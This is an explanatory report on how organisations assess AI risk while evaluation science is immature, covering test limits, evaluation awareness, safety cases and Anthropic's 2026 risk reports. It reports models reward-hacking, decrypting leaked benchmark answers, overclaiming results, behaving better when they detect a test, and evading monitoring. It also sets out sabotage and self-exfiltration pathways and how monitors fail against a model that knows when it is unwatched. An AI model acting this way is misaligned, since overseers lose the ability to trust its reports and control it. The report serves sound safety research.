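# How organisations govern AI risk when evaluation science is immature

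## Why can tests not yet show that an AI system is safe?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide whether a system is safe enough for a given purpose. Developers train AI models, and frontier developers train the most capable ones. Deployers use systems that somebody else built. Both rely on evaluations, which test what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do despite its safeguards. Safeguards are the filters, access limits, monitoring and other measures that make harm less likely or less severe. A developer may release a model, hold it back or add safeguards based on the results. Yet the field has no agreed measure of safety. Before February 2025, the British government's testing body (UK AISI, now called the AI Security Institute) judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was "too nascent"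 for an independent test to certify a system as safe. Testing has since become much more sophisticated, but that judgement still stands.

### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill, the tester hides a short string of text in a target computer, and the model has to break in and find it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 71 such tasks that AISI gave to ten models.

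A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI placed four models in simulated deployments and looked for sabotage of research, but found none.

A safeguard test measures whether people can get past an AI system's protections. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a public competition in which volunteers attacked models released by seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

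In every one of these tests, the reassuring result is that something did not happen: the model did not find the flag, the model did not sabotage the work, or the attackers did not get through. The system being safe is only one of several possible reasons for such a result.

### Where risk management depends on measurement

Risk management follows a sequence that Ziosi and colleagues take from international standards. An organisation identifies what could cause harm, analyses how severe and likely the harm is, compares the result with its risk tolerance (the amount of risk it has said it will accept), reduces the risk if it is too high, and monitors the system in use.

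Every step of risk assessment needs measurement. To identify risks, people draw on records of past failures, but public databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, which favour cases that attracted attention. Analysing a risk means estimating its severity and likelihood. Judging whether it is acceptable requires a figure for the risk and a figure for the limit. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples of such limits from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

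Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are preset levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that ability shows only that a harm is possible. The harm's likelihood also depends on who wants to cause it and what else stands in their way. This difficulty also affects the later steps. To reduce a risk, an organisation has to know how much of it a safeguard removes, and many AI safeguards are too new to have an operating record. To monitor a risk, the organisation needs to have made a forecast that it can compare with what happened.

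### What a mature measure has

A police breath-alcohol meter is a useful comparison for AI tests. It measures a defined quantity, the mass of alcohol in a volume of breath. Repeated readings agree closely, and engineers know the size of the error, which courts allow for. Decades of records also link the readings to crashes, so a legislature can pick a limit and defend it. The methods for establishing these things come from metrology, the science of measurement. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI testing instead developed within machine learning, around benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare their models.

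AI tests fall short on all four properties. "Ability to assist a cyberattack" has no unit, so a score is only the share of tasks a model solved in one collection, under one set of rules. Repeatability is poor because small changes to a prompt's wording or the surrounding software can change the result substantially, as Ziosi and colleagues point out.

Testers also don't know how large their errors are, and some sources of error are discovered late. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found one when they checked how researchers measure a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers show the model real conversations and ask it to rate how much each one looks like a test. The ratings should not have depended on which model originally produced the conversation, but this accounted for 11.25% of their variance, enough to change the ranking of models.

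The link to outcomes is the weakest of the four. Schwartz and colleagues note that even a comprehensive set of benchmarks gives only a partial view of what happens when people act on a system's output.

### Weak effort, worn-out tests and leaked answers

A model may fail a task because the task is beyond it, or because the test did not draw out its full ability, which researchers call elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues tested how much elicitation matters with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave the models far more tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, than benchmarks normally allow. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly and had them summarise their earlier work when their memory filled up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many fields, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 percentage points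 to the average score. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though the test used only 12 problems and results varied widely between models.

Scores on other benchmarks hardly changed, with a software engineering test and a medical one each gaining about 0.3 points. Readers therefore cannot apply one general correction to published scores. The capture-the-flag results are the most worrying for safety. All ten models' scores were still rising at the cap of 50 million tokens, so the tests showed only a minimum for their hacking ability. Newer models also made better use of large budgets, so a test with a fixed, modest budget misses more of what each new generation can do.

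The gain on Humanity's Last Exam may overstate what real users would see, because in half of the runs the software told the model whether each answer was right. Real users seldom have that feedback, and without it the gain drops to 8.3 points. This is less of a concern for hacking, since an intruder usually knows whether a break-in worked.

A test can also become too easy. Once the best models score near the top, the test can no longer separate them, and researchers call it saturated. AISI runs two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over through a long chain of steps. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both from end to end. Completing a range still shows considerable skill, but the developer can no longer use that test to make the simplest argument for safety, that the model tried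 and failed. If no harder test exists, the developer is in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity".

Scores can also be wrong because a benchmark's questions and answers have spread across the public web, where they may end up in a model's training data or the model may look them up during the test. Schwartz and colleagues list such leaks among the causes of falsely high scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an example from BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information online. Its answers had already leaked through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing, located the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Its score on those questions did not measure what the benchmark's designers intended, though it possibly measured something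 more impressive than web search. A leaked capability test at least overstates the danger, but a leaked behaviour test can understate it, because a model can learn what good conduct looks like in the test scenarios and nowhere else.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law applies to surrogates, which are easy measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters, and every AI test score is a surrogate. Schwartz and colleagues describe how developers tune models to public rankings that confer prestige, so that scores rise faster than the models' usefulness.

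Training rewards a model for scoring highly on a task, so if the scoring has a flaw, the model can earn the reward by exploiting the flaw instead of doing the task. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak tendency for models to exploit such flaws more often when they spend more effort on reasoning, with large differences between models.

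Goodhart's law can also affect tests for cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on honeypots, which are environments built to offer a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice read the runs more closely, the model's descriptions of its solutions did not match the numbers in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable scoring. Peralice provisionally concluded that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5, and that it improved only in setups that a model can recognise as honeypots. Goodhart's law would produce this pattern if the model had been trained on similar honeypots, but an experiment on the finished model cannot show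 whether it was.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Li and colleagues measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and having each model sort them. Their main score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months.

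Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test, but not whether recognising it changes their behaviour. Evidence on that question is mixed. In a further experiment, peralice added one line to the start of a honeypot task, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single honeypot, and peralice calls it very tentative.

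Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a seemingly contrary result at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to how often it handled a safety-relevant situation correctly. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and naming the right objective and naming a wrong one shifted the results in opposite directions. The two experiments may be compatible, because the line that peralice added told the model that the test measured behaviour as well as that it was in a test. If that explains the difference, testers should worry less about whether a model suspects a test and more about whether it can guess what they are looking for.

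Models may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic examines their internal states as well as what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, reviewers connected an internal recognition of the test to a concrete choice that the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of which way those choices went, or how far. This is a serious objection, because testers need to know the size and direction of a bias to correct for it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites one clue from an older model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some honeypots when Anthropic's researchers artificially suppressed signs of test awareness.

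*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being in a test that the evaluator could not rely on the results. AISI's researchers are somewhat less worried in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They argue that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because testers care most about situations in which nobody yet uses these models, but that a test still fairly represents real use if the same tasks would arouse the same suspicion there. This argument holds only as long as testers can match their tasks to those the model would face in real use.

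### The gap between test and use

Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in actual use. All six did worse in the tests, which is surprising because most discussion of evaluation awareness assumes that models behave better when tested. The gap was widest in the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of what the test was about. A developer who had assumed the usual bias would have raised their estimate of the danger when the tests already overstated it.

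Awareness is only one source of the gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, adds that tests cover too few situations and that those situations are unlike ordinary use. To address both problems, OpenAI takes recent real conversations, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each and has the new model continue from there. Before it knew the results, OpenAI also registered predictions of how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur when people used its model GPT-5.4 Thinking, which AI testers rarely do. A record of right and wrong predictions shows how well a test predicts real behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the method can detect only behaviour common enough to appear in current traffic, so it misses rare disasters and uses that have not yet begun.

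Tests made of short exchanges will also miss failures that arise only over long tasks, where steps that are each permissible can add up to an outcome that nobody wanted. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. It concluded that its tests should match the mix and length of real tasks, and it built new ones from the failures it had observed.

### The rule of three

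Even if testers had a test that models could not recognise, with tasks that fairly represented real use, a clean result would not rule out failures. Testers could use statistics to calculate how high the failure rate might still be.

By the rule of three, if n independent tests show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To see why, let p be the true chance that the system fails on any one use. The chance that all n tests come out clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a clean run leaves plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n.

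After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003, or 300 failures in a million uses. That might be excellent for a chatbot's minor errors, but it is no assurance for an action that could do irreversible harm on a service that handles millions of requests a day. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets the aviation figure of one in a billion would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure, so aircraft engineers calculate that risk from the failure rates of components.

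Small test sets are much more likely to miss uncommon failures. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming tools, some from a public dataset and the rest from the research organisation Transluce's own work. The study found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severe misreporting of success in roughly another 2%. Ruling out a 2% failure rate takes about 150 tests without a failure. A developer who ran only 30 tests would miss a behaviour that common more than half the time.

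The rule also flatters the tester, because its conditions seldom hold:

- The tests must be independent. If a developer runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, and failure depends mainly on the scenario, the effective number of tests is nearer 100 than 10,000, and the bound is nearer 3% than 0.03%.
- The scoring must catch every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles.
- The tests must resemble use. No number of clean runs on easy cases limits the failure rate on hard ones.

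The calculation hardly applies to safeguards, because it assumes that inputs arrive at random, while attackers choose theirs deliberately. Even if only one request in a billion defeats a filter, an attacker looking for it may find it in an afternoon and then send it as often as they like.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A finding that no failure was seen describes only past behaviour. AISI's result on research sabotage is a finding of this kind, and it would remain true even if the four models later sabotaged research.

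To say that a system passed a test is to say that its results met a standard, such as no more than one failure in 10,000 runs. The claim is only as good as that standard and the reasons for it. If a developer picks the standard after seeing the results, saying that the system passed adds nothing to those results.

No finite set of tests can support the forecast that a system will never fail in use. If a system passes all n tests, that supports a weaker claim, that its failure rate is probably below 3/n in use that resembles the tests. This resemblance needs separate evidence, which Hsu and Arnesen's comparison and OpenAI's registered predictions are attempts to provide.

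The claim that a system cannot fail covers every input anyone could ever supply. Establishing it would take a proof, or a barrier that works however the model behaves. The closest developers have come is to argue that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, whatever people ask of it. That argument relies on capability tests with strong elicitation, and scores on the hacking tasks were still rising when AISI stopped measuring them.

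When a company announces that its testing found no evidence of dangerous behaviour, a hurried reader will tend to think the company has claimed that the system is safe, though it has only reported what its tests found.

### How much of this is a scientific problem?

Better science would fix some of these failures, but perhaps fewer than one would expect. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management for frontier AI and listed 39 open problems. They label 8 as a lack of scientific or technical consensus, 18 as conflicts with established risk management, and 12 as poor implementation of what people already agree on, and leave one unlabelled.

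Many problems with capability tests have no agreed solution, including how to keep the tests valid and reproducible as models grow stronger and how to infer real-world effects from the results. Other problems arise where AI practice conflicts with the methods of older industries. Established risk management defines tolerable risk in terms of harm, while frontier developers define it in terms of what a model can do, and a more precise capability test would not resolve that mismatch. How far to rely on capability tests at all is another of these conflicts.

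The proportions may be misleading, because the review presents its list as illustrative and warns that a topic with few listed problems may be unexplored. Some of the labels are also debatable. Whether monitoring stays accurate as users and models change sounds like a technical question, but the review classifies it as a conflict with established practice.

Failures of implementation are the hardest to excuse. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include a safety margin when they apply their thresholds. The margin allows for tests that fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people bypass. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often omit it. Developers can't be certain how wide the margin should be while the tests' error is unknown, but they can choose a width now and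 publish their reasons.

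## What questions do organisations ask in place of a safety score?

No test score can certify an AI system as safe, so an organisation that wants to use an AI system has to argue from evidence that it is safe. Assurance is the engineering term for producing the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated claim about a system. Engineers organise this work around assurance questions, which somebody has to answer with evidence before anyone trusts the system for a given use. No standard list of these questions exists. The seven below come from older safety engineering, other fields that check claims, and what AI developers have published.

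- For which use is the system safe? British defence standards ask whether equipment is safe for a given application in a given environment. A model that is safe as a writing aid may not be safe once it can make payments.
- Against which threat? Computer security analysts begin by listing who might attack a system and how. A filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a determined criminal.
- On what evidence? Anthropic promised that for sufficiently capable future models it would set out the evidence on their abilities, their alignment and their safeguards, as Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, recount.
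- Under which assumptions? Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists four ways in which its assessment of misalignment may be wrong. One is that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.
- What would show the claim to be false? The philosopher Karl Popper made this question the mark of a scientific claim. Safety engineers use it to look for doubts that would defeat an argument.
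- Who has checked? Financial auditing is the usual precedent, and the terms of the check matter. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that part of the August report for the nonprofit evaluator METR, they worked from the company's internal version alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.
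- What happens if the claim is wrong? Nuclear engineers plan for this with defence in depth, which means several independent safeguards, arranged so that no single failure causes disaster.

A test score helps answer the question about evidence, but not the other six. How good the answers need to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. A shoe shop whose chatbot recommends the wrong size can refund the customer, so a short trial may be enough evidence. But a developer whose model tampers with the company's own safety research may not find out until the damage has spread to later models.

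### How a safety case works

A safety case combines the answers into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear power and offshore oil industries used safety cases long before AI developers adopted them.

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle complaints and pay refunds of up to £50 without human approval. The safety case for the agent starts with a claim, which should be specific enough to be proved wrong: in this role, the agent will not cost the bank more than £100,000 a month in mistaken refunds.

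The bank breaks that claim into smaller ones that together would make it true: no single refund exceeds £50, the agent rarely pays a refund it shouldn't, and staff would notice and stop a sudden surge. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. The bank can show that its payment software rejects refunds above £50, run the agent on several thousand past complaints to measure its error rate, and hold an unannounced drill to test whether staff notice and stop a surge.

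Next, the bank looks for doubts that could defeat the argument, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, somebody might discover a wording that always produces a refund and use it 3,000 times over a weekend, costing the bank £150,000. The trial on past complaints would not have revealed this, because none of those customers was attacking the agent. The drill may not help either if nobody is on duty on a Sunday.

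The bank can answer the doubt with more evidence, change the system, weaken the claim or abandon the plan. Changing the system is easiest here. If the payment software also caps total payouts through the agent at £3,000 a day, the loss stays below £100,000 a month whatever anyone types. The argument then depends on the payment software rather than the agent's behaviour.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

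In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues classified the arguments a developer might use in a safety case for advanced AI. Developers now mostly use three of them: the model lacks the ability to cause a given harm, safeguards would prevent it, or the model's behaviour can be trusted.

The simplest argument is an argument from inability. If a model cannot write working attack software, nobody needs to ask whether it would do so or whether a filter would catch the attempt. The evidence comes from capability tests. The argument holds only for a limited time, because each new generation of models can do more.

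An argument from safeguards allows for the possibility that a capable model might misbehave. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Safeguards against misalignment resemble those a company uses against a dishonest employee. The developer limits what the model can access, runs it in isolated environments, protects the files that contain it, and has people review the code it writes before using that code. Other programs monitor the model's actions and written reasoning. Some block suspicious actions immediately, while others search the records afterwards, which may be too late to prevent irreversible damage. A developer can test these safeguards by having people or another model act as a misaligned model and try to get past them.

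The argument from trust is that the model would not do the harm even if it could. The evidence for it comes from behaviour tests, knowledge of how the developer trained the model, and examination of the model's internal states. Evaluation awareness makes this argument the most fragile of the three.

Developers usually combine the three, so that a weakness in one is not fatal. Combining them helps less than it seems to if all three rest on the same assumption.

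### From a pilot to regular risk reports

Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025 was an early attempt at a complete argument about sabotage risk. Bowman and colleagues knew of no other frontier developer that had prepared one. They concluded that Claude Opus 4, then several months old, posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage that would contribute to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They did not think these two points were enough, so they also analysed the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one.

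The document is called a risk report because it does not argue that the risk fell below a level fixed in advance, as the term "safety case" might imply. The choice of name was honest, but an estimate of the risk leaves readers to decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. If the document had argued that the risk was below a stated limit, everybody would be able to see if that argument failed.

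The Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments that Anthropic (2023) has repeatedly revised, required a full argument only for models that crossed a threshold for automating AI research. By February 2026, the company found that ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold took more subjective judgement than it liked, so it wrote a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 without concluding that the model had crossed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets rules for periodic risk reports, which are published assessments of the risk from a developer's models, with the reasoning behind them.

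Over this series of reports, Anthropic has narrowed its claim about what its models cannot do. As the models became able to do the work that sabotage requires, Anthropic came to claim only that they could not do it secretly. In the full text of the pilot, Anthropic (2025) began with the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks. In the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, weak performance on complex tasks had become one support for a more limited claim, that the model could not undermine the company's assessment of its alignment. In April 2026, Anthropic claimed only that Mythos Preview's ability to deceive was not great enough to invalidate the evidence, and disclosed that earlier versions of the model had in rare cases actively disguised what they were doing.

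### Anthropic's argument of August 2026

The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally. Its section on misalignment concerns a model using wide powers inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The section does not cover honest mistakes or sloppy code.

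Anthropic lists eight pathways to such harm. A model could hold back effort across safety research, or undermine particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or poison those models' training data. It could copy itself to outside computers and operate there, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

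Anthropic then sorts the misalignment that might lead down these pathways. Misalignment is known if the company has reason to think that it exists, and severe if it could contribute to one of the pathways. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

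risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The total is the sum over three kinds of misalignment. Five of the report's eight numbered claims supply the factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards fail to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
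| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claims 7 and 8 cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the threats well enough. Claim 8 is that deliberately built-in misalignment poses little risk, because it would be hard to do undetected and few people would have a motive. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports most of the others. From these claims Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low, a more cautious rating than the "very low" its reasoning about the eight pathways would have given.

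The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its factors. Anthropic rates them in words, so readers cannot check the multiplication. The division between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is also less reassuring than it looks because, as thezvi points out, a model could misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, and it would then pass every test but misbehave throughout its real work.

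On Claim 7, thezvi objects that Anthropic wrote the list of pathways and then prepared a defence for each one. Success against eight foreseen pathways is weak evidence that the defences would work against an unforeseen one. Anthropic could test this by asking outsiders to devise new pathways and trying the existing defences against them.

### How much rests on Claim 1

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do poorly in tests of the necessary skills: reasoning without writing it down, leaving incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only when they could get away with it. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that this evidence comes from evaluations. A model with strong covert capabilities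 might recognise those too and hide its skill.

Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too. For Claim 3, for example, it gives four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that each makes hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it very unlikely. Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if those models were not hiding anything, and the same is true of the alignment assessment.

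Claim 5 depends on Claim 1 in another way. For reversible harms, Anthropic argues that a model would have to make many attempts, that some would occur where monitors are watching, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then act. If the attempts are independent and each has a 20% chance of being caught, the chance of missing all of 20 attempts is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But a model that can detect when it is unmonitored would make its attempts then, and more attempts would hardly raise the chance of catching one. thezvi adds that staff already see and tolerate some misaligned behaviour, so a serious attempt may not stand out even if a monitor records it.

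Claim 6 is the most vulnerable to this problem. The claim is that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from hidden pervasive misalignment. thezvi rejects it, arguing that misalignment this widespread could have stayed unknown only by escaping detection, so there is little reason to expect the same safeguards to stop it.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1% chance of hidden pervasive misalignment, and safeguards would let 40% of the harm through. If Claim 1 is false, the figures are 10% and 90%. Somebody who is 90% sure of Claim 1 should then expect this share of the potential harm:

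(0.9 × 0.01 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9) = 0.0036 + 0.0090 = 0.0126

That is about 1.3%, and roughly 70% of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that Claim 1 is false. With numbers like these, better evidence for Claim 1 would help more than further work on most other claims.

### What it is worth to have seen nothing

Much of Anthropic's evidence has the same form: the company looked for a kind of dangerous behaviour and did not see it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of such a result. Let p be the probability that the problem exists before anyone checks, which statisticians call the prior, and let d be the chance that the check would reveal the problem if it were there. If the check never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result

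P(problem | nothing seen) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If the prior probability of a problem is 10%, 100 of every 1,000 models have it. A check that detects the problem 90% of the time catches 90 of them. The other 10 pass, along with the 900 sound models, so a model that passes has a 10 in 910 chance of having the problem, or about 1.1%. If the check detects the problem only half the time, 50 of the 950 models that pass have it, or about 5.3%. If the check cannot detect the problem at all, the probability stays at 10%.

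A clean result is therefore evidence, but its strength depends on d, and a developer that reports the result without an estimate of d leaves out the number readers need to judge it. Developers can estimate d by training a model to misbehave and counting how often their checks detect the misbehaviour. In Anthropic's experience, deliberately misaligned models did not misbehave subtly, but a model that became misaligned by accident may be harder to catch. Anthropic became less confident in this evidence after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026.

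A check must also cover the right data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set while assembling material for METR, and a fourth incident turned up there in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

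The first search found three of the four incidents, which suggests a detection rate of 75%, although four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. The wider search is much better evidence that nothing comparable remains. But the models had not tried to conceal these break-ins, so finding them is weak evidence that the company would find misconduct a model was hiding.

Repeating a check helps if its misses are independent. If a model has a 10% chance of having a problem, passing two independent checks that each detect the problem half the time lowers that chance to 2.7%. But suppose that one in ten of the models with the problem can hide it from every check. Of 1,000 models, 100 have the problem and 10 of those can hide it. Those 10 will pass along with the 900 sound models however many checks the developer runs, so the probability cannot fall below 1.1%.

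### The Nimrod Review

The main objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Their writers know from the start which conclusion they are supposed to reach, so they tend to collect evidence for it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, has argued that safety analysis should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. A related worry is that producing the document becomes the goal and people stop thinking about the danger it describes.

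On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. In 2009 the Nimrod Review, the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left around 40% of the hazards open and around 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete.

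Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. The assumption was based on not having seen a problem. Thirty years of flying would have exposed a common fault, but was a weak check for a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot pipe.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", for much the same reason that Bowman and colleagues later called theirs a risk report. He also recommended that they be short and easy to understand, whereas Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long.

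The best reply to the objection is to have reviewers try to defeat the argument. Independence alone isn't enough, since the Nimrod project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, signed off the work without examining it properly. A reviewer asked to break the argument will look for hazards like the Nimrod's hot pipe, while one asked to confirm that a document is complete will look for missing sections.

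Anthropic's pilot came closer to the second approach. METR and an internal team that stress-tests the company's alignment work both reviewed the report, with access to evidence beyond what it contained. According to Bowman and colleagues, both accepted the overall risk assessment but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. The exercise led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of the threats, and contributed to training changes meant to make its models' written reasoning easier to monitor. This is good evidence that hostile review improves an argument, but neither review rejected the conclusion, so it is not yet known what Anthropic would do if one did.

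Claim 1 is the obvious part of the August argument to test. A reviewer could train a model to conceal a dangerous aim, give it to Anthropic's auditors without telling them what was wrong with it, and publish how often they discovered the aim.

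## How do organisations state what they do not know?

A safety case or risk report ends in a judgement, such as Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from misalignment is low. Anyone who acts on that judgement needs to know how far off it could be, and why. Organisations state this uncertainty in several ways, from a single word to a full range of probabilities.

### What an error bar covers

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different score, and statisticians call this chance variation sampling error. For a proportion p measured on n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 0.049. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from 50% to 70%. With 10,000 tasks, it would narrow to between 59% and 61%. When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an approximate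 95% interval.

A larger sample of hacking puzzles cannot show whether the puzzles measure the danger to a hospital's computers. If they are a poor guide to real attacks, adding more of them only narrows the interval around the wrong number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection as Ziosi and colleagues, that ability is not the same as risk. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling.

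An organisation may also have overlooked a harm, and so have no test for it and no score whose uncertainty it could report. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* says Anthropic's support for its list of eight pathways amounts to little more than having tried its best to think of them.

A developer that reports "60%, plus or minus 10 points" has therefore stated its sampling error and nothing else.

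### Words for risk

Frontier developers mostly state their overall judgements in words rather than numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic rated as "very low but not negligible" both the risk of sabotage by its models and the risk that they would help somebody make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from new kinds of weapon "low", with substantial uncertainty. Such ratings are quick to read and do not imply more accuracy than the evidence supports, but readers attach their own probabilities to them.

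People can agree to call an event a "serious possibility" while disagreeing about how likely it is. In 1951, American intelligence analysts used that phrase to describe the chance of an attack on Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official told him that he had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

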